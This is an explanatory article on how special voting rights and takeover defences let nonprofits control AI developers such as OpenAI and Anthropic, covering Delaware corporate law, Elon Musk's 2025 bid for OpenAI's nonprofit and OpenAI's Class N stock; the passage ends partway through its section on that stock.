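# Special voting rights and takeover defences for nonprofit boards that control AI companies

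## How a nonprofit can control a company, and how control can be taken

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence answer to a nonprofit or a trust rather than to the investors who own most of their shares. In the best-known case, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation picks the whole board of OpenAI Group PBC, the business that makes ChatGPT, although it held only about a quarter of the shares when the present structure began in October 2025. Similarly, a majority of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Both arrangements rest on special voting rights, which give one class of stock more votes, or a different kind of vote, than its share of ownership would. Such rights also work as a takeover defence, which is any rule or device that lets a board or holder block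 an unwanted buyer.

A developer that believes its technology could do great harm may have to delay or scrap a profitable product, and directors chosen by investors have a reason not to do so. If someone other than the investors chooses the directors, the developer can take the investors' money without letting them make that decision.

### Who decides what in a company

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice the board hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company day to day.

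Stockholders decide much less. They elect directors every year and vote on what Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* calls fundamental changes, such as mergers and amendments to the certificate of incorporation (the charter, or founding legal document, which fixes the rights of each class of stock). They cannot order the board to release or cancel a product. They can vote in different directors, and by default a majority of the shares can also remove a director between elections without giving a reason. The power to choose directors therefore amounts to control, even without a say over any single decision, because directors can lose their seats if they make decisions that the holder of that power opposes.

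The default voting rules also make a board election close to all-or-nothing. Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win. If a company has 100 shares and five board seats, a stockholder with 51 shares can fill every seat, because its five candidates get 51 votes each and their rivals get at most 49. Fewer shares are often enough, because a meeting needs only a majority of the shares to be present. If the holders of 51 shares attend, 26 votes win every seat in a two-sided contest. A charter can give a minority a better chance of winning a seat by allowing cumulative voting, which lets stockholders put all their votes behind one candidate.

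An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a charter can separate the two. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares and pays out $100 million a year, and a nonprofit holds 26 of the shares while investors hold 74. With one vote a share, the nonprofit collects $26 million a year and the investors choose the board. Now suppose the company issues the nonprofit one extra share, which earns nothing but has the sole right to elect directors. The payouts stay the same, but someone who buys all 74 of the investors' shares gets $74 million a year and can't elect any directors. The nonprofit could even sell that buyer its own 26 shares and still elect the whole board, despite no longer having any financial interest in the company.

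The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, called Class N stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the 2025 restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. With one vote per share, the Foundation would have had slightly fewer votes than Microsoft. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. They belong to a coalition of OpenAI's critics and mean this as a warning to anyone thinking of buying the shares.

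### A corporation that nobody owns

A nonprofit corporation has no owners who could sell it. Under the Delaware Code, a nonstock corporation issues no shares. It has members instead, and its documents determine who the members are and what they vote on. OpenAI's founders chose this form for their nonprofit.

OpenAI sent its founding papers to California's charity regulator with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate, dated 8 December 2015, rules out both stock and members, and irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its charitable purposes. The bylaws, however, make the directors in office the corporation's members. The members elect the directors each year, can remove any of them with or without cause, and cannot transfer their membership. Lawyers call a board that elects its own directors in this way self-perpetuating, and such boards are common among charities.

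At least one of those bylaws must have changed since, because they allowed no more than seven directors and the Foundation now has 11. For a would-be buyer, the absence of stock matters most, because a bidder rejected by the directors cannot appeal to stockholders, as it could in an ordinary company.

A nonprofit can own and control a business. The Delaware Code allows any Delaware corporation to hold and vote shares in another, with no exception for charities. The nonprofit's directors decide how it votes its shares, that vote elects the company's directors, and those directors choose the chief executive. Whoever controls a majority of the nonprofit's board therefore also controls the company.

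Anthropic and the business at the bottom of OpenAI's corporate chain are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation meant to produce one or more public benefits, which its charter must name, and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

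Public benefit corporation (PBC) status affects what directors must weigh but has no effect on who is elected. If a PBC has ordinary one-vote shares, a buyer of 51% could elect a new board, and the two could then approve a charter amendment dropping the public benefit. OpenAI's protection against such a buyer comes from its special stock rather than its PBC status.

### OpenAI's structure since 2015

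OpenAI began in December 2015 solely as a nonprofit. It told the California regulator that it would do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's later plans.

Donations on that scale could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. They signed agreements that put the company's charter of principles first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the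 subsidiary at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

OpenAI then went further, proposing that a PBC run and control the business while the nonprofit kept shares in it and concentrated on charitable work. The signatories of the open letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop the plan. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated the original plan and its successor for a year and a half and had won concessions through extensive negotiations.

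The version of its restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit in charge. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission as its parent. OpenAI removed the profit cap and instead gave the Foundation ordinary equity, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, though its right to remove them is not exclusive, as Not for Private Gain noted in an update that November.

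A stock-market listing would be the next large change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not rush into one (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December 2026 OpenAI had moved the date to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Not for Private Gain* (2026), from the group behind the open letter, asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its power over the board after the listing.

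### Seven routes to control

Someone can try to gain control of such a company, or weaken another party's control, in seven ways. The voting rules given here are Delaware's defaults, and a charter can make most of them stricter.

1. A buyer can purchase shares from the stockholders, usually by offering more than the market price. Where each share has one vote, a little over half of them is enough to replace the board.

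2. A challenger with a small stake can try to win a board election. It puts up its own candidates and asks other stockholders for their proxies, meaning authority to vote on their behalf. The directors cannot put off the vote for ever. If a company has set no date and 13 months pass after its last annual meeting, any stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one.

3. A buyer can offer to purchase the nonprofit's assets, which may include the stock that controls the company. Under the Delaware Code, a sale of substantially everything needs the approval of the nonprofit's board and of a majority of the members who elect that board. In OpenAI's 2017 bylaws those were the same people. A merger offers no way round them, since Delaware does not let a nonprofit nonstock corporation merge with a PBC. Elon Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI's nonprofit took the asset route.

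4. The company can issue new voting stock. A holder with 51 of 100 votes falls to 49.5% once the board has sold three new votes to somebody else. A new class with its own right to elect directors could do more damage with a single share. If the charter already lets the board set the terms of new classes, the Delaware Code requires no stockholder vote.

5. The company can amend the charter, which is where special voting rights are written down. Under the Delaware Code this takes a board resolution and a majority of the votes, and also a majority of any class whose rights the change would harm. A nonprofit that holds all of the special class can therefore refuse. The nonprofit's own charter is easier to change, because by default a majority of its board can amend it without asking anyone else's consent.

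6. Insiders can capture the controlling body. It keeps every vote it had, but its directors come to see matters as the company's managers or investors do, or they are simply the same people. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, by the count of OpenAI Report Card, a site run by critics. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

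7. Funders, staff or governments can apply pressure from outside the boardroom. Staff can threaten to leave, and a government can hold back a contract or a permission. SoftBank's $40 billion investment of April 2025 shows how a funder does it: part of the money depended on OpenAI changing its structure, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*.

Buying shares and winning a board election are ordinary takeovers. Either can be a hostile takeover, which is an attempt to gain control of a company against its board's wishes. An offer for a nonprofit's assets is also a takeover bid and may be unwelcome, but the sale cannot go through unless the nonprofit's board agrees. The company's own directors initiate new stock issues and charter amendments, and may use them to let a buyer in or keep one out. Capture and pressure are not takeovers, because they don't require anyone to acquire anything.

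A special share with the sole right to elect directors blocks the first two routes almost completely, and the class vote on amendments gives its holder a good defence against the fifth. These rights do very little to prevent capture or pressure. OpenAI's history suggests that this gap matters. OpenAI itself proposed the change that would have ended the nonprofit's control, reportedly to meet investors' demands for a simpler structure, and no outsider had to win a vote before it could do so.

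## Elon Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI's nonprofit

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. At the time of the bid, he ran a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and was suing OpenAI to stop a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

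### What the group offered

Musk's lawyer, Toberoff (2025), set out the proposal in a four-page letter of intent to OpenAI's directors. The buyers were xAI, six investment firms including Baron Capital and Valor Management, and others he did not name. They expected to pay about $97.375 billion in cash for "all assets" of the nonprofit.

The buyers mainly wanted the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI's for-profit companies. Toberoff based the price on the assumption that the nonprofit had "ownership and complete control" of them, as OpenAI had said in public. The buyers would therefore have gained both the power to run the business and a claim on any profits above the investors' caps. Toberoff gave a single figure for both. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk's $97 billion offer for OpenAI's assets lands in Oakland*, the nonprofit would have continued as a charity with cash instead of a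 business, and with more assets than almost any other charity in the country.

Under the letter, the buyers would owe nothing until both sides had signed a full agreement, and the price could still change in the negotiations. Before signing, they wanted to audit OpenAI's accounts, review its tax and legal position, study its financial projections and question its managers. They could withdraw if the results did not satisfy them. The deal would not depend on outside loans, and they expected to close it within 30 days of finishing their checks. The offer would lapse on 10 May 2025, or as soon as OpenAI declined it in writing.

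Since xAI was one of the buyers, those checks would have given a direct competitor access to OpenAI's books. The letter had no confidentiality clause, although the two sides could have signed a separate confidentiality agreement.

Sam Altman, who was both a director and chief executive, quickly rejected the offer, according to AFP's *Musk to pull OpenAI bid if it stays non-profit* (2025). The full board took four days to decide. According to counterclaims OpenAI (2025) later brought against Musk, the board commissioned legal and financial analyses of the terms and asked senior employees for briefings. It rejected the bid unanimously on 14 February. "OpenAI is not for sale," its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in a statement that called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI reportedly considering special voting rights for nonprofit* (2025).

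### Why the board could simply refuse

A bidder for an ordinary company can bypass the directors and make an offer directly to the stockholders, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, a sale would have needed the votes of the same people who rejected Musk's offer.

A high price also puts less pressure on a charity's board than on a company's. In an ordinary takeover, the stockholders would receive the money, and they may punish directors who reject the offer. OpenAI's nonprofit would have had to spend Musk's $97.4 billion on its mission, so no individual could have profited from it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, adds that the nonprofit's directors were responsible only for the mission and had no duty to take the best price, which made refusing easier.

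OpenAI's own plan would have removed this protection by giving the nonprofit shares in the new company instead of control over it. If the nonprofit had held 26 of every 100 shares, roughly what it received that October, and each share had carried one vote, a bidder could have taken control by buying 51 of the other 74 without the nonprofit's consent. Fewer might have been enough, since some stockholders never vote. Private companies usually restrict who may buy their stock, so the danger would have been greatest after a stock-market listing.

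### Special voting rights as an answer

On 18 February, four days after the rejection, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman and other directors were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board. The rights would let the board overrule large investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to a Reuters summary carried by TechCentral. The newspaper cited people with direct knowledge of the discussions, and OpenAI had made no firm decision.

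The nonprofit already controlled the whole business before the restructuring, and special voting rights would have let it keep some of that control afterwards, although some of the coverage described them as new powers. The board did not need these rights to block Musk's offer, which it had already rejected. They would have been useful against a later bidder who tried to buy shares in the new company.

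David Meyer, in an item for Nusca's newsletter *How OpenAI will fend off Elon Musk* (2025), compared the idea with Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, where he owns less than 15% of the company but nobody can remove him. The board was reportedly also considering a poison pill, a plan that lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once one buyer's stake passes a set size. As chair of Twitter, Taylor had tried one against Musk in 2022, but Musk still bought the company.

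As Nolan points out, special voting rights would also have partly answered critics who said that OpenAI was abandoning its mission, because the nonprofit's board would have kept real power. Toberoff still objected, telling the *Financial Times* that the directors were selling OpenAI's assets "to themselves at a fraction of what Musk has offered".

### A public price for the nonprofit's interest

The bid also mattered to OpenAI's restructuring, in which the company had to settle how much the nonprofit should receive for what it was giving up. No market price existed, and the less the nonprofit got, the more of the company would be left for investors and employees. In early January Toberoff had written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to arrange competitive bidding so that the charity would get fair market value, according to Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led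 group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. His clients made their bid the following month.

Musk's bid was far above the other sums then reported for the nonprofit. The for-profit side would pay the nonprofit an estimated $30 billion, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk's $97 billion flustered OpenAI*, while Nolan writes that Altman had reportedly suggested around half of Musk's figure. Investors had valued the whole company at $157 billion in October 2024, and funding talks in early 2025 suggested a valuation of $260 billion to $300 billion. The table shows each sum as a share of those valuations.

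| Sum for the nonprofit | Share of $157 billion | Share of $260–300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated payment, $30 billion | 19% | 10–12% |
| Altman's reported suggestion, about $49 billion | 31% | 16–19% |
| Musk's bid, $97.4 billion | 62% | 32–37% |

In October 2025 the Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. The stake was worth a third more than Musk's offer, but it was a smaller share of the company than his offer represented at early 2025 valuations. The Foundation also kept control, which it would have given up by accepting Musk's offer. By the time of a trial in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers valued the stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

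A 26% stake is well above what the earlier figures would have come to at the higher valuations, so the bid may have helped the nonprofit. OpenAI complained in its counterclaims that Musk was trying to raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation, and that this had caused confusion. But the two attorneys general were reviewing the terms at the same time and had the legal power to object, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Musk.

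The price was also weak evidence of value. It came from a competitor, in a non-binding letter. Toberoff wrote that the buyers had used projections of OpenAI's finances, but OpenAI said it had never published any or given them to the investors he named. OpenAI also alleged that the number was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science-fiction novel *Look to Windward*.

Even so, some nonprofit lawyers expected the offer to cause OpenAI trouble. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre for philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, said on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in February 2025 that the board faced a difficult choice, because it had to consider which proposal would better serve the charity's purpose. The attorneys general could ask the same question about OpenAI's own plan, under which the nonprofit would give up control and turn to general charitable work.

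### The May 2025 reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its caps on investors' returns. Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. He did not give Musk's bid as a reason.

His account is plausible, since the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring and Musk's group could not force a sale. The bid probably had more influence on how the nonprofit kept control. A minority holder with ordinary votes cannot guarantee itself a majority of the board, so the nonprofit needed either most of the shares or special voting rights. OpenAI chose special voting rights that October, with its Class N stock. Within days of OpenAI rejecting Musk's bid, the *Financial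 Times* had reported that the company was considering something similar.

### Whether Musk meant it

Two days after Musk made the offer, his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its restructuring plan, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI if it gives up* (2025). Otherwise, they wrote, the charity should get what an independent buyer would pay. Taken at face value, the filing suggests that Musk, a former donor, cared more about stopping the restructuring than about buying anything.

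Musk's lawyers maintained that the bid was serious and that OpenAI would have known this if it had looked at the offer closely, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files countersuit against Elon Musk's 'bad faith' attacks*. In a filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025), OpenAI said Musk had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance the purchase, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter.

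OpenAI called the bid a sham. It pointed out that the letter came with no proof of financing, and that Toberoff gave it to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. OpenAI also found the timing suspicious, because six days earlier a judge had heard Musk's request for an order blocking the restructuring and had not yet ruled. She refused the request in March. Altman said Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Asked Mark Zuckerberg to Join OpenAI Buying Bid*.

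OpenAI's best evidence came from Ron Baron, whose fund was one of the bidders. He said on CNBC that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. According to OpenAI, he also suggested that the aim was to obtain "discovery" (access to an opponent's documents in a lawsuit) and to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

Most of this evidence comes from a party to the lawsuit, and buyers often send a first letter before they have arranged all the money. Baron's remarks are harder to discount, but they don't prove that Musk would have backed out if the board had accepted. He may have been willing to buy OpenAI and equally content to obstruct it, in which case both sides were partly right.

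The courts have not settled the dispute over the bid. Within days of the offer, OpenAI told the judge that it showed a competitor's motive behind Musk's suit, while his lawyers called it "entirely irrelevant" to the order they were seeking, Piedmont Exedra reported. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims alleging that the bid was an unfair and fraudulent business practice under California law and had interfered with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for damages and an order against further interference.

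Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims that August, according to Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Musk had invoked the litigation privilege, which protects statements made as part of a court case. The judge found that his publicity for the bid was too far removed from the case to qualify, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). Her ruling let OpenAI pursue the counterclaims but did not decide whether the bid was a sham.

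The bid came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's claims. The judge paused the proceedings to look into the circumstances of the offer, and later rebuked Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony about it, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, Fortune (2026) reported. That left open whether the bid was sincere. OpenAI's countersuit was to continue regardless of the verdict, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Musk OpenAI Lawsuit Verdict*.

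## The corporate law that allows special voting stock

Delaware law lets a company divide up its votes almost any way it likes, as long as its charter sets out the division. Existing law therefore allowed OpenAI to give its nonprofit the power to appoint a whole board.

### Classes of stock and the votes they carry

Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a corporation issue several classes of stock with full votes, limited votes or none. The statute sets no limit on the gap between a class's votes and its share of the profits. One share could carry a billion votes, or no ordinary vote and a single special power.

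Voting rights can also depend on outside events, including a decision by a particular person or body, if the charter clearly explains how the event changes them. A charter can therefore include a sunset, which ends special voting rights after a set time or event, or it can increase those rights. The stock of Anthropic's trust at first carried the right to elect one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design.

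Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code, a charter can give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, set how long those directors serve, and give directors unequal votes. On a board of five, for example, a nonprofit could elect one director with five votes, who would outvote the other four if they had one vote each.

By default, only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. Otherwise the other stockholders could undo the class's choice. The section does not give the class this exclusive power over removal for cause, such as serious misconduct.

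A right to elect a fixed number of directors does not guarantee a nonprofit a lasting majority on the board. Suppose the charter lets the nonprofit elect three directors on a board of five. The bylaws normally fix the size of the board, and they are easier to change than the charter. If the company enlarges the board to seven, the nonprofit still elects three directors but loses its majority. To prevent this, the charter can fix the size of the board or give the nonprofit the right to elect a majority, whatever the board's size.

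Stockholders cannot normally give directors orders, but section 141 lets a charter assign a particular decision, such as whether to release a product, to someone other than the board. Whoever receives that power also takes on the board's duties for that decision.

### How a charter protects the rights in it

Under Section 242 of the Delaware Code, only the board can propose a charter amendment, which makes the charter hard to change from outside. Even someone with every vote would first have to elect a board willing to propose the change. If a nonprofit elects the directors, a hostile buyer will probably be unable to do that.

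Holders of a class of stock can veto charter amendments that harm the class, even if the charter gives them no vote. They can also veto an increase in the number of shares the company may issue in that class, unless the charter waives this protection. With a waiver, the company could create more special shares and issue them to someone else, who could then outvote the nonprofit within its own class.

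The class vote in section 242 applies to charter amendments. A merger can also cancel or replace shares, but by default the special class has no separate vote on mergers, so a careful drafter gives it a veto over them. Section 242 also does not protect the mission if the nonprofit itself agrees to give up its rights, as OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have required. Any objection would then have to rest on charity law.

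Section 102 of the Delaware Code allows a charter to require more than a simple majority for any corporate action, whether the vote is among stockholders or directors. Under section 242, repealing such a clause takes at least as many votes as the clause requires. If changing a company's stated mission takes 80 of 100 votes, a buyer with 79 can neither change the mission nor lower the threshold. In an ordinary company, however, that buyer could still elect the whole board without changing the mission clause. A supermajority clause can only block decisions, and it would also block a nonprofit that wanted to make the mission stricter.

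### Why a charter is stronger than a contract

A company could instead grant a nonprofit its powers by contract, or its board could adopt a policy of following the nonprofit's wishes. A policy is the weakest option because the directors who adopted it, or any directors a new owner elects, can repeal it by majority vote.

A contract binds the company even after the board changes, but until recently it was unclear how much power a contract could take away from a board. Kenneth Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014 with 96.8% of the votes and an agreement that required his approval for the board's major decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund sued in 2023. In February 2024, J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck down much of the agreement. Under section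 141, a company can take decisions away from its board only where the statute or the charter provides for it, so a stockholder agreement is not enough.

Delaware's legislature responded within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of the Delaware Code has allowed a company to promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's approval. The change did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

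In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the fund had waited too long to sue. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141. The justices reasoned that the same terms would have been lawful in the charter, so the agreement was at worst "voidable", meaning that it stood unless somebody challenged it in time.

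Companies can now rely on such contracts with more confidence, but a charter right is still stronger. Under section 122(18), a contract term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter. The two parties can usually change a contract without the other stockholders' approval, and a company that breaks one may have to pay only damages.

A contract can also give its holder less than it appears to. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) concerned an agreement that let an insurance company's founders choose the nominees for a majority of board seats, as long as they kept at least 10% of the shares. The founders had sold enough stock to lose their majority of the votes. In 2022 the company made their 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, the share price fell by more than a fifth in a day, and a stockholder sued.

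The settlement, which Laster approved in June 2026, made clear that other stockholders could nominate rival candidates. It also let the board decline to endorse the founders' nominees if its duties required that. The founders can still pick candidates, but they need other people's votes to get them elected. A nonprofit whose charter right makes it the only voter can elect its candidates on its own.

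### What public benefit status adds

Section 365 of the Delaware Code does not rank the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could probably defend in court either delaying a risky product for a year or releasing it to keep up with a competitor.

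The directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so a member of the public cannot sue them for neglecting the mission. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

The difference is large for a company of OpenAI's size. Based on the value of the Foundation's stake in October 2025, 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion, whereas after a listing a stockholder could sue with $2 million of shares.

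Winning such a case would still be hard. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the charter can exempt directors from paying damages for it. As of May 2025, no reported case had enforced the balancing duty in more than a decade of PBC law, according to a follow-up letter on OpenAI's restructuring from Not For Private Gain (2025).

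The letter also argued that controlling the votes would not fix the weak duty, because directors must balance the same interests whether a nonprofit or investors elect them. If the nonprofit fired one director for putting profit first, the replacement might feel bound to make the same choice. The signatories therefore wanted OpenAI's charter to put the mission above profit. They were right about the legal duty, but they probably underestimated how much it matters who chooses the directors. The law protects almost any reasoned balance, so directors who care about safety have plenty of room to favour it.

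A hostile buyer's directors would have the same freedom, and could give profit more weight without amending the charter. Removing the public benefit altogether is also easier than it used to be. An older version of the law required a two-thirds vote for certain amendments and mergers, according to material from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021), but the current version does not.

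### What a controlling stockholder owes the others

Delaware courts impose fiduciary duties of care and loyalty on stockholders who control a company. Since 2025, section 144 of the Delaware Code has defined a controlling stockholder as anyone who has a majority of the votes for the board or the right to choose most of the directors. The definition also includes anyone with at least a third of the votes whose authority over management gives them equivalent power. It doesn't depend on the size of the holder's financial stake, so the OpenAI Foundation would be a controlling stockholder even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

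A controlling stockholder has very limited duties to the other stockholders when it refuses a change. It does not have to sell its shares just because a sale would profit the others, and it can vote against a merger that the directors think is good for all stockholders. If a bidder offered OpenAI's investors twice the value of their shares on condition that the Foundation gave up control, the Foundation could refuse without breaching any duty to them.

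Laster (2024) explained in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* that the rules are stricter when a controller uses its votes to change the status quo. Edward Lampert controlled a retailer whose independent directors planned to liquidate the weaker of its two businesses. Lampert thought the plan would destroy value. He used his votes to change the bylaws to make the board approve the plan twice, thirty business days apart, and to remove two of the directors who supported it most strongly.

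Laster held that a controller who votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. This standard is lower than the one for directors, who must actively promote the company's interests. Lampert also had to show that he had a proper aim and used reasonable means, and Laster found that he did. But Lampert later bought out the other stockholders at an unfair price, and the court ordered him to pay about $18.3 million plus interest.

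By this reasoning, a nonprofit that replaced a company's directors to stop the release of a profitable AI model would owe the investors these limited duties, and they might argue that it had harmed the company on purpose. The ruling does not clearly settle that claim, because Lampert was an investor trying to protect the value of his shares in an ordinary company, rather than a charity with a mission to protect. The ruling also left open how strictly courts should review a controller who changes the status quo on a "clear day", according to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review*.

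A controller that directs the company's business, instead of just voting its shares, takes on the same duties as a director. A nonprofit that gave the company's managers orders about a release might therefore have more to justify than one that only replaced the board.

The 2025 changes to section 144 limit a controller's liability for damages to cases of disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. Gross negligence, which Laster had treated as a breach, no longer leads to damages by itself, although a court could still order the controller to stop.

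The changes also protect deals between a company and its controller, such as a sale of new shares to the nonprofit. A court cannot block the deal or award damages for a breach of fiduciary duty if any one of these conditions holds:

- A committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to reject the deal, approves it in good faith and without gross negligence.
- The deal depends on a vote of the disinterested stockholders, and a majority of the votes they cast are in favour.
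- The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

Taking a company private requires approval from both the committee and the disinterested stockholders, unless the deal is fair. The committee could be hard to form if most of the company's directors also sit on the nonprofit's board, since a close relationship with the controller can disqualify a director.

According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many observers saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware. Stockholders challenged it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the justices found the law neither unlawfully stripped the Court of Chancery of its powers nor unlawfully cancelled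 existing claims.

Ann Lipton, a law professor, said in Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* that the Moelis ruling and the court's approval of Elon Musk's pay at Tesla suggested more leeway for controllers. That leeway would help a self-interested founder as much as a nonprofit defending its mission. Section 144 still allows courts to block devices meant to prevent a change of control.

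### Stock-exchange rules and the timing of a listing

A company that lists its shares must also follow its exchange's rules. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq normally require that most directors be independent, and that independent directors oversee executive pay and the choice of board candidates. They exempt a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, from these requirements. A company would appear to qualify if a nonprofit alone elects its board, though it would still need an independent audit committee.

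The exemption would let a nonprofit fill the board with its own directors and the company's managers, but this would remove a safeguard against managers gaining too much influence over the people meant to supervise them. Choosing not to use the exemption could make it easier for a company to use the protections in section 144, because a listed company's director is presumed to be disinterested if they meet the exchange's independence tests, applied to both the company and the controller.

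Exchange rules can also limit a right that Delaware law permits. Kenneth Moelis's agreement entitled him to put his chosen directors on board committees, but he waived that right to accommodate exchange rules for companies without a controller, as Laster noted in the Goosehead case.

Both exchanges also bar a listed company from unequally reducing the votes of its existing public stockholders, for example by issuing a new class of stock with extra votes. The rule does not stop a company from listing with classes that already carry unequal votes, and such a company can generally issue more shares of an existing high-vote class.

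A company that wants special voting rights therefore needs to create them before it lists. If OpenAI had gone public with only one-vote shares, it could not simply have responded to a hostile bidder by issuing its nonprofit a new class of stock with the sole right to elect directors. OpenAI created its Class N stock in October 2025, while it was still private, so investors in a later listing will be buying shares in a company whose board the nonprofit already appoints.

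## OpenAI's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, which only the foundation holds. The class may consist of a single share. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the company's certificate of incorporation allows it to issue 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the one share above 17,870,000,000 is probably the Class N share.

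The newsletter Obsolete published a copy of the certificate with its article *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* on the day of the restructuring. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains the certificate's main terms. Fried and Reiter both work at Harvard and consider structures of this kind risky for investors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or California agreement, covers many of the same rights. It records what OpenAI told the state about the new structure, and the attorney general relied on it when he agreed not to object.

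### Appointing and removing directors

Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. The certificate provides this power through voting rights. As Fried and Reiter describe it, one Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the voting power in any election of directors, which is enough to fill every seat. The Foundation would keep that majority however many other shares OpenAI Group issued.

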